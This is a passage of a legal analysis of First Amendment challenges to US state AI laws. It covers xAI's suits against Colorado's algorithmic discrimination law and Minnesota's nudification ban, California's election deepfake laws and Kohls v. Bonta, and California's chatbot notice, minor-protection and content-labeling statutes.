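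*Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973) may help Colorado most because the losing party was a newspaper. The paper printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women and defended the layout as editorial judgment. The Court ruled against it 5–4, reasoning that because discriminating in hiring was illegal, the city could also stop the paper from helping employers do it. A developer with a strong claim to be like a publisher could still lose on similar reasoning if its product helped employers discriminate.

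Colorado could also argue that the word "unlawful" in its definition limited the law to treatment and impacts that other laws already prohibited. On that reading, the law mainly required developers to take care not to contribute to existing offenses. xAI read the definition more broadly, as covering statistical imbalances with no discriminatory motive. The wording leaves some doubt, but the narrower reading gives "unlawful" a purpose and would avoid much of the constitutional problem.

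The exception was also narrower than xAI suggested in its complaint, where it said a developer could gain a safe harbor by building an AI whose sole purpose is to increase diversity. The text protects only uses that expand a pool, such as advertising an engineering job to more women, and does not mention choosing among the people who apply. A state may also treat the same act differently depending on the motive. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Court unanimously upheld a longer sentence for a man who had chosen his victim by race, and distinguished *R.A.V.* because St. Paul's ordinance was aimed at expression. The exception therefore seems to support xAI's equal protection claim better than its speech claim.

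The main weakness in Colorado's answer is that xAI does not do the hiring or lending. The state would be regulating how a company designs a system that produces text, and *Chiles v. Salazar* requires courts to look at what a law does in the case at hand, regardless of what it does in other cases. The strength of each side's argument therefore depends on how someone uses the model.

### A model that ranks job applicants

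Suppose an employer asks Grok to rank 500 job applications, then interviews the top 20. Suppose also that Grok consistently ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones.

The employer uses the ranking to turn people away, although it consists of words and numbers and looks like an opinion about which applicants are stronger. If a human manager had written the same list for the same reason, the First Amendment would not protect the employer from a discrimination suit. The ranking also resembles the trading signals in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, at least if the employer follows it without judging for itself, as customers followed those signals.

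xAI could reply that the employer should answer for its own decisions. Yet SB 24-205 made developers responsible only for risks from intended and contracted uses, and xAI lists screening résumés as something human resources staff can do with Grok. Its consumer terms prohibit using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about employment, while its terms for businesses contain no express ban. xAI could probably have reduced its duties by adding one. Existing discrimination law may reach software suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company's screening software had discriminated against him.

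The burden on xAI's speech depends partly on how it would comply with the law. xAI claims in its complaint that every method of compliance requires changing the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning, but then cites research on reducing bias by changing only the prompt. If adding an instruction to the hiring product is enough, xAI can leave the rest of Grok alone. Colorado would probably win on this example, with the court either treating the law as a regulation of conduct or applying intermediate scrutiny.

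### A chatbot asked about racial justice

If Colorado ordered xAI to make Grok answer yes when a user asks whether the United States should pay reparations for slavery, the order would discriminate by viewpoint. Courts would almost certainly strike it down if they hold that the First Amendment protects chatbot outputs, whether based on the developer's rights or the users'.

SB 24-205 contained no such order. An essay on reparations does not decide whether anyone gets a loan or a job, or treat anyone unlawfully. xAI tried to connect the law to political answers by treating Grok as a single system that was high-risk as a whole because some customers use it for consequential decisions. Even if all of Grok were high-risk, the duty of care concerned discrimination against people, not opinions about race.

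xAI has a better argument based on side effects. The same model may serve both the recruiter and the person asking about reparations, so retraining it for one could change its answers to the other. This would be a real burden on speech, even if Colorado did not intend it. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would have to ask whether the law burdened much more speech than preventing discrimination required. That would take evidence about whether retraining does change political answers and whether a prompt or a separate hiring model would work as well. No court heard any.

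One clause in the statute looks like an attempt to influence what chatbots say. It excluded systems that answer questions in ordinary language from the definition of "high-risk" if their developer had a policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. But the exclusion did not apply to a chatbot that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other chatbot was already outside the definition, so the clause seems to have had no legal effect. A cautious developer might still have adopted such a policy, which would have given xAI a more direct objection than its argument about training data.

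### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Donald Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order on December 11, 2025, four months before xAI sued. The order said the law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

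A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needed help from Congress or the courts. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would replace the differing state rules. Congress had not passed a national standard when xAI sued.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The department has since also filed in xAI's Minnesota case.

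The executive order had criticized ideological bias in models, but the department's claim in Colorado was about equal protection. It argued that companies facing liability for disparities would adjust their systems by race and sex until the disparities disappeared, so the law would cause discrimination. The choice of claim also has a procedural explanation, because the department relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives it a right to join equal protection cases of general public importance, according to the court order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. If the department won on equal protection, the court might not need to decide xAI's speech claim.

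### The halt and the replacement law

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement among xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado to pause the case. Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations from before a court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or from the 14 days after the ruling. The agreement also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Chung approved the pause because the parties wanted it and it would save them litigation costs, and he did not assess the constitutional claims.

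Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law does not repeal SB 24-205 until January 1, 2027, so the old law remained law after its June 30 start date, but Colorado never enforced it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the provisions that xAI mainly attacked: the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception. It applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and housing. Starting on January 1, 2027, a developer that markets or licenses a system for such decisions must

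- tell deployers about its intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations,
- describe the categories of training data, as far as it knows them,
- provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and
- report significant updates and keep records for three years.

Deployers must tell people that they use the technology. If the result is unfavorable, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and request human review of the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Developers can still be liable under existing discrimination laws in proportion to their fault, but only when a deployer used the system as the developer intended or agreed.

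The new law also lets a developer qualify for the chatbot exclusion by not offering the chatbot for consequential decisions and by prohibiting users from relying on its content to make them. The developer no longer has to prohibit "discriminatory or harmful" content, so the exclusion now depends on how people use the outputs rather than on their content.

As of November 16, xAI had not amended its complaint to challenge SB 26-189 or asked for an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. Colorado published draft rules in October and must adopt final ones by January 1. If Colorado meets that deadline, xAI's request for an injunction is due by late January 2027, and the pause on enforcement will continue at least until a judge rules on it. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses cannot rely on Weiser's informal promise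 to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

If xAI challenges the new law on free speech grounds, it will have little basis for arguing that Colorado is dictating Grok's opinions, and would have to object mainly to the documents it must give deployers. Most of these describe the developer's own product, so Colorado would have a good argument for lenient *Zauderer* review if the court considers them commercial speech. The description of known risks and of circumstances in which nobody should use the system is easier to challenge, because it requires some judgment as well as facts.

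## Bans on fabricated images: Minnesota's nudification law and California's election deepfake laws

Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, bans a kind of output, whereas Colorado's law could influence Grok's outputs only indirectly. xAI's suit against the Minnesota law, *X.AI v. Ellison*, therefore raises the free speech question more directly. California and Minnesota have also passed laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. The four laws apply to different people.

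| Law | What it targets | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Services that make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people | The toolmaker, or whoever else runs the service | On hold during xAI's appeal |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Deceptive fakes about candidates, officials and voting | Anyone who distributes them | Struck down in 2025; the state appealed |
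| California AB 2655 (2024) | Deceptive election fakes that users post | Large platforms | Blocked in 2025 under a federal statute; the state appealed |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law (2023) | Realistic fakes spread shortly before an election | Anyone who spreads them, arguably including platforms | In force |

### What HF 1606 prohibits

In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony and cites an estimate that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Minnesota's law targets the tools used to make such images,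 whereas ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that other laws on sexual deepfakes typically punish the people who use the tools.

The text appears in the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user "nudify" an image or video, or do it for the user. An image counts as nudified if

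- someone has altered or generated it to show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is that person's own.

HF 1606 takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being". HF 1606 exempts services that require the user to have substantial technical or artistic skill. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and people shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

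Minnesota's nudification law has no exception for consent, news, art or medicine. It also imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable for an image it neither knew about nor intended to allow. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

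### Sexual images a state can ban

A state ban is legally safest when it covers only speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Obscenity is one such category, but the term is narrower in law than in everyday use. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A picture of someone standing naked usually doesn't qualify, so obscenity law does not cover many of the images that HF 1606 does.

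In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban child sexual abuse material even when it is not obscene, mainly because making it requires the abuse of a child. That reasoning does not cover every AI-made image. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones, because nobody had abused a child to produce them. The Court also rejected the government's argument that such images might encourage abusers, finding the link too indirect.

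*Ashcroft* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of real children, though the Court remarked that such images are closer to those in *Ferber*. The Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Minnesota, considered one in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where a man had put an 11-year-old girl's face on a picture of a woman having sex. The court held that the image was not in the unprotected category, but it upheld his prosecution under strict scrutiny because the image harmed a real child. Minnesota can therefore very probably ban nudified pictures of real children. The state's brief goes further than *Anderson* by saying that AI-made pornographic images of children have no First Amendment protection.

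Defamation law can cover a fake nude that viewers take to be real, if it damages the person's reputation and the publisher was at fault, but it does not cover obvious parody. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously protected a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

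HF 1606 mainly addresses harm to privacy and dignity, but the Supreme Court has not recognized a general exception for speech that invades privacy. A new exception needs a long tradition of regulation behind it, so a state cannot create one just by showing that a kind of speech does more harm than good. The federal government proposed such a balancing test in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about animal cruelty videos, and the Court called it "startling and dangerous".

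A state can still defend a privacy law under the ordinary First Amendment tests. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her having sex and sent it to dozens of people. The court held that the First Amendment protects such images but that the law survived strict scrutiny. The law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image and knew, or should have known, that the person shown had not consented, and it had exceptions for medical, newsworthy and other purposes.

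The attorney general's brief cites *Casillas* to support its claim that nonconsensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected", but the court did not hold that. The decision also shows what HF 1606 lacks, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) called *Casillas* a clear roadmap that the legislature ignored. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but said the final one did not strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims.

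### xAI's overbreadth argument and the state's defense

xAI says it does not dispute Minnesota's interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes of real people without their consent. Its main argument is overbreadth, the usual ground for a facial challenge to a speech law: HF 1606 covers too much protected speech, even if the state could validly apply it to some people. The Supreme Court allows such challenges because people who fear punishment may stay silent instead of suing. For the same reason, a company can sometimes rely on the speech rights of people who are not in court.

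xAI needs that last rule because its own terms forbid users to nudify real people. It says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts over child exploitation images and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The state argues that these facts defeat the claim: xAI punishes users for the very images the law bans, and has even sued some of them, so it cannot speak for them.

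That objection is strong for fake pornography but weaker for other outputs. xAI claims that the law also covers pictures it wants to allow, such as shirtless politicians, and its interests match its users' on those pictures. The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* also let a chatbot company assert its users' rights, though that decision does not bind a court in Minnesota.

The state's second argument is that xAI is not speaking at all. In its brief, the state notes that xAI calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and describes the outputs as images "that users create". The state concludes that HF 1606 regulates what a product can do, as did the order against DVD-unlocking software in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It also relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a ban on breaking the digital locks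 on copyrighted works and compared tools for doing so to lock picks.

The comparison to DVD unlockers is imperfect because an unlocker and the ban on it both work the same way whatever film is on the disc, while a court applying HF 1606 has to look at the picture to see whether it shows a breast or a thigh. A ban on using software to create images of one subject looks content-based, and *Chiles v. Salazar* makes it harder for a state to avoid that conclusion by saying it regulates conduct. The state replies that only intermediate scrutiny applies because the law targets the harm regardless of any message in the image, but the harm comes from what the image shows.

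If strict scrutiny applies, the state has to show that no less restrictive law would work as well. xAI proposes enforcing the laws against sharing such images instead. One of these is the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which also requires websites and apps to have a process for removing the images. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that a person is injured when the tool creates the image, and that laws on sharing do nothing until someone finds the image or identifies the person who made it.

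This is a good reason to regulate toolmakers, but it does not explain why the law has no exception for consent. Minnesota could have regulated them and still allowed adults to edit pictures of themselves.

The Justice Department entered the case on August 18 as part of the federal campaign against state AI laws. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), it argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no position on the injunction. Going further than federal law does not violate the First Amendment, but the comparison could help xAI show that a narrower law exists.

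### Three test images

If a woman uploads a clothed photo of herself and asks Grok for a realistic nude portrait to give her husband, HF 1606 prohibits xAI from providing it. The state answers that she can take a nude photo instead. That answer might satisfy intermediate scrutiny, which depends partly on whether a law leaves other ways to communicate. It is weak under strict scrutiny, because the state justifies the law as protecting people from images they did not agree to, and she asked for this one.

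An anatomical drawing of a breast falls outside Minnesota's nudification law if it shows nobody in particular or does not look real. But if a cancer patient uploaded a clothed photo to see how she could look after reconstructive surgery, a realistic result would meet both parts of the law's definition. The exemption for technical skill might apply if a surgeon shaped the image with specialized software, but it would not if the patient typed a request to Grok. If her original photo already showed her breasts, the law would probably not apply, because the tool would not have added an intimate part.

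xAI's example of a political caricature, as TechSpot reported, depicts J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. A sumo wrestler's costume leaves the chest, thighs and buttocks bare, so the image seems to show several intimate parts. The state says the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because no reasonable person would believe such an image.

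The statute's actual test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part is the politician's own, and someone could know that Christie never wrestled and still think the chest looked like his. The state's brief also seems inconsistent. It says that the law exempts satire, but just before that, it describes a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman as acceptable "so long as" nobody makes it with an automatic tool. The state thus seems to concede that the law would stop Grok from making the picture.

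A Minnesota court could avoid the problem by reading the law to cover only images that viewers would think are real, but a federal judge has less freedom to rewrite a state law. The attorney general has therefore suggested that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means if state law gives no clear guidance.

HF 1606 covers some protected speech, including the portrait, the surgery preview and probably the caricature, but xAI must show that it covers a substantial amount. Legislators heard an estimate that users of an AI tool on a prominent social media site made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office identifies the tool as Grok. These figures do not measure violations of the law, because "sexualized" may be broader than "nudified". But xAI gave no comparable figures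 for harmless images that the law would ban, and after *Moody v. NetChoice* a court may count that against xAI.

The law's lack of a knowledge requirement may give xAI a better argument, because it affects every application of the law. *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, supports this argument. xAI says strict liability leaves it no practical choice but to restrict image editing, much as cautious booksellers would have dropped lawful books. The state can reply that a developer controls its own model and filters, whereas a bookseller did not write the books, and that HF 1606 carries no criminal penalty. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

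### The orders so far

None of the court orders addresses whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request in a two-page order on July 31, writing that xAI's delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had directed both sides to discuss leaving things as they were until a hearing, but they could not agree.

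His September 4 order also rested on xAI's delay, the lack of irreparable harm and the balance of interests. It did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Frank said the constitutional questions were complex and needed full examination, Outlook Business reported.

Two Eighth Circuit decisions from 2026 supported his approach. One was the February ruling against Mary Franson, who had waited 16 months to challenge the state's election deepfake law. In the other, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, the court reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. xAI had waited less than three months, but the state pointed out in its brief that challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same start date, had sued early enough to get a ruling before the ban took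 effect.

Frank then refused to block the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). The Eighth Circuit granted an injunction on October 2 (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*). The appeal was still pending on November 4.

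Courts usually consider the chance of success before granting this kind of relief, so the order is a good sign for xAI. But a win on appeal could mean only that Frank was wrong about delay and harm. The injunction's protection may also be limited. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, and an order against the attorney general would not normally stop people shown in the images from suing under the law.

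### Kohls v. Bonta

Courts have ruled more clearly on political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal and signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September. Kohls immediately sued, in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

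AB 2839 applied to anyone who distributed a "materially deceptive" fake knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and some fakes about election officials, voting machines and ballots. For most content, the ban covered the 120 days before an election. People who received a fake could sue the distributor. The law allowed parody only if it was labeled as manipulated.

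Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, leaving in place only a disclosure rule for audio-only messages. He applied strict scrutiny and wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". AB 2839 covered not only false statements that damage a reputation, which defamation law already covers, but also content that might only lose a candidate votes. Mendez thought people could answer deceptive videos with their own speech, and that existing laws offered narrower remedies.

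The parody label was a separate problem because its text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in a video and stay on screen throughout. Mendez found that the label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video, leaving little room for the joke. Political satire is not commercial speech, and even the lenient *Zauderer* review of commercial disclosures does not allow unduly burdensome ones. His objection does not rule out smaller labels, including the notices that California requires outside elections.

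In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. California appealed his rulings to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

### Section 230 as a separate ground

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove certain deceptive election content and label other content after users reported it. The social network X, which like xAI belongs to Elon Musk, challenged the law alongside Kohls. Mendez also ruled against this law in August 2025, but on the ground that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal immunity for platforms that host users' posts. He did not decide the free speech claim.

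A platform can win under Section 230 even if the First Amendment would allow the state's law, because a federal statute overrides a conflicting state one. But this protection is less secure than the First Amendment's, since Congress could amend Section 230.

Section 230 would probably help xAI much less in Minnesota. It covers information someone else provides, and a company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the content. When a user uploads a photo and Grok returns a nude version, Grok has generated the part the law prohibits. xAI's complaint relies on the First Amendment alone, according to AI Challenge Watch. A website that only hosts images its users made elsewhere would have a better Section 230 argument, and HF 1606 expressly leaves the federal protection unchanged.

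### Minnesota's election deepfake law

Minnesota's law dates from 2023 and carries criminal penalties. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), it applies to people who spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, if they know or reasonably should know that it is fake. They must also intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Unlike AB 2839, the law does not let people comply by labeling the deepfake.

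Kohls and Franson challenged this law too. In January 2025, federal judge Laura Provinzino held that Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because he labeled his videos as parody and no reasonable viewer would think they were real. The Eighth Circuit upheld Provinzino's refusal of an injunction in February 2026. It based its ruling against Franson on her delay. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional.

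In March the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, supported a request for the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In August the state was still citing the February decision, which suggests that the full court had not set it aside.

X filed its own suit in April 2025. Provinzino ruled that December that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim before any enforcement, and its First Amendment claim was still pending but on hold, according to FindLaw. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune that he was "almost positive" the law would be struck down. He also warned that criminal penalties would lead platforms to remove anything that might be a deepfake. The law remained in force in mid-2026, mainly because its challengers had run into procedural obstacles.

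### Why political falsehoods get more protection

In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. A federal law made the lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, said that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. He noted that fraud, perjury and defamation laws all require more than falsity, usually a specific harm. He added that the government could have answered such lies by publishing a database of real medal winners.

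Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, cast the other two votes. He would have applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that a broad power to punish lies could let officials selectively pursue their political opponents.

The Eighth Circuit applied *Alvarez* to elections in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). It struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions, reasoning that opponents could answer them. That precedent is a serious obstacle for the state's election deepfake law. Minnesota could argue that a realistic video misleads people more effectively than a written claim, and that a candidate has no time to answer one released the night before an election. But a 90-day ban also covers videos that a candidate would have time to answer.

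Unlike political lies, fake nudes injure a particular person, and correcting the record does little to repair the injury. Both differences matter under *Alvarez*. Guistolise and the man who made the images of her both knew they were fake, yet she testified that she was afraid to leave her house for weeks. A ban on fake nudes also gives a state less opportunity to protect its own officials from criticism than a ban on false campaign videos does.

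That makes a carefully drafted ban on nonconsensual sexual images easier to defend, and it explains why xAI chose politicians as its example. If HF 1606 covers the sumo picture, Minnesota is restricting political satire as well as sexual abuse, and the reasoning that supports banning fake nudes of private people would not justify banning the caricature.

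## Chatbot notices, content labels and protections for minors: California's SB 243 and SB 942

A state that could not ban a chatbot's outputs might still be able to require a notice about them. California relies heavily on notices in SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, and on hidden labels in SB 942, which covers AI-made images, video and audio. It amended both laws in September 2026. SB 942 now requires less disclosure that viewers can see, while a new statute, Adam's Law, goes beyond notices and restricts what a chatbot may output to a child. Such restrictions are much harder to defend under the First Amendment than notice requirements are.

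### SB 243's duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can give humanlike responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, so SB 243 matters to frontier developers too.

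| Duty or remedy | What it involves | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Since January 1, 2026 |
| Suicide protocol | Keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details | Since January 1, 2026 |
| Suitability warning | Tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Since January 1, 2026 |
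| Reminders for known minors | Tell them that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of it at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break | Ends January 1, 2027 |
| Sexual content limits for known minors | Take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and outputs telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Ends January 1, 2027 |
| Annual report | Give the state's suicide prevention office the number of crisis referrals and a description of the company's protocols | Starts July 1, 2027 |
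| Private suits | Injured people can seek a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Since January 1, 2026 |

SB 243 itself provides for enforcement only through private suits. That could delay a First Amendment challenge, because a developer that wants to challenge the law before anyone sues it needs an official to name as a defendant, as abortion providers found in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*. But California's attorney general could probably enforce SB 243 through the state's general law against unlawful business practices, which would make him a suitable defendant.

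### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, along with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors. From January 1, 2027, a company must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. Most of the other duties don't start until July 1, so the text seems to leave a six-month gap after the old rules end.

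According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must then

- assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and publish a child safety policy,
- turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes these settings, and
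- take reasonable measures to prevent a list of outputs.

The list includes encouragement of self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. It also includes obscene material, simulated romantic interest, "excessive praise or flattery", and claims that the chatbot is human, conscious or capable of emotion. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

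In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064*, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. Because a language model's outputs are partly random, few developers could have ruled out such outputs, and Newsom thought the bill might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures, so a single bad output does not necessarily violate it.

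### SB 942's labels

The legislature postponed SB 942's start date from January 1, 2026, the date given in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*, to August 2. From then on, a company whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly users had to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio the system created, though text needed no label. The company also had to offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting its own system's content, as TechInformed reported.

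Those rules lasted less than two months before SB 1000 changed them on September 30 (text published by CalMatters, 2026). Companies no longer have to offer a visible label. The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information about where content came from would damage trust. The hidden label is still required where technically feasible and must give the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The detection tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", and a company may direct users to someone else's. SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so small developers now have the same duties.

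Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation. Further duties begin for large online platforms on January 1, 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later.

### Which notices are easiest to defend

SB 243's notice that a user is talking to an AI is a short factual statement about the product. If a court treats the notice as commercial speech, it should pass *Zauderer* review, although judges disagree about how far that test extends. California would have a good argument even under a stricter test. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made paid fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. But it added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. SB 243 similarly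 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, and only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

The annual count of crisis referrals is also a fact, though a high count could mean either that many users are in distress or that a company's detection system has a low threshold for making referrals.

SB 243's suggestion to take a break is advice, and its warning that chatbots may not suit some minors is a judgment. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has let governments require businesses to give some advice. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let the city make phone shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal exposure guidelines, and refer them to the manual for safe use. But in 2009 it rejected a large "18" label that California tried to require on violent video games, partly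 because it expressed the state's controversial opinion of them. SB 243's warning is milder than that label, and the statement that chatbots "may not be suitable for some" minors is hard to call false.

Lawsuits over social media will probably show how much advice a state can require. On November 13, 2026, the trade association NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) objected on the association's behalf that the state had scripted the messages. NetChoice also noted that a court had blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reported that California faces a First Amendment suit over its own social media warnings. SB 243 is less vulnerable than these laws because companies choose their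 own wording and need not endorse a claim about mental health.

SB 942's hidden label contains only facts and takes up no space on the screen, unlike the parody label that Judge John Mendez rejected in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The more serious objection is that the label could expose people who publish images anonymously, because a company might be able to match the label's unique identifier to a customer's account. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). California can reply that the label does not have to name anyone and that the law bars the verification tool from revealing personal information without the person's consent. The tool raises a smaller speech question because it is mostly a service that companies must provide.

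### The suicide protocol

SB 243's suicide protocol requires a notice and restricts content. The notice, a hotline number, is factual and brief, but the duty to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" restricts outputs because of their subject. *Garcia* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects those outputs. If it does, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Before SB 243 became law, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the bill's language was too broad and would invite First Amendment suits, ArcaMax reported.

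Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether California's law is narrow enough. The Minnesota Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, because they covered too much general discussion, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide.

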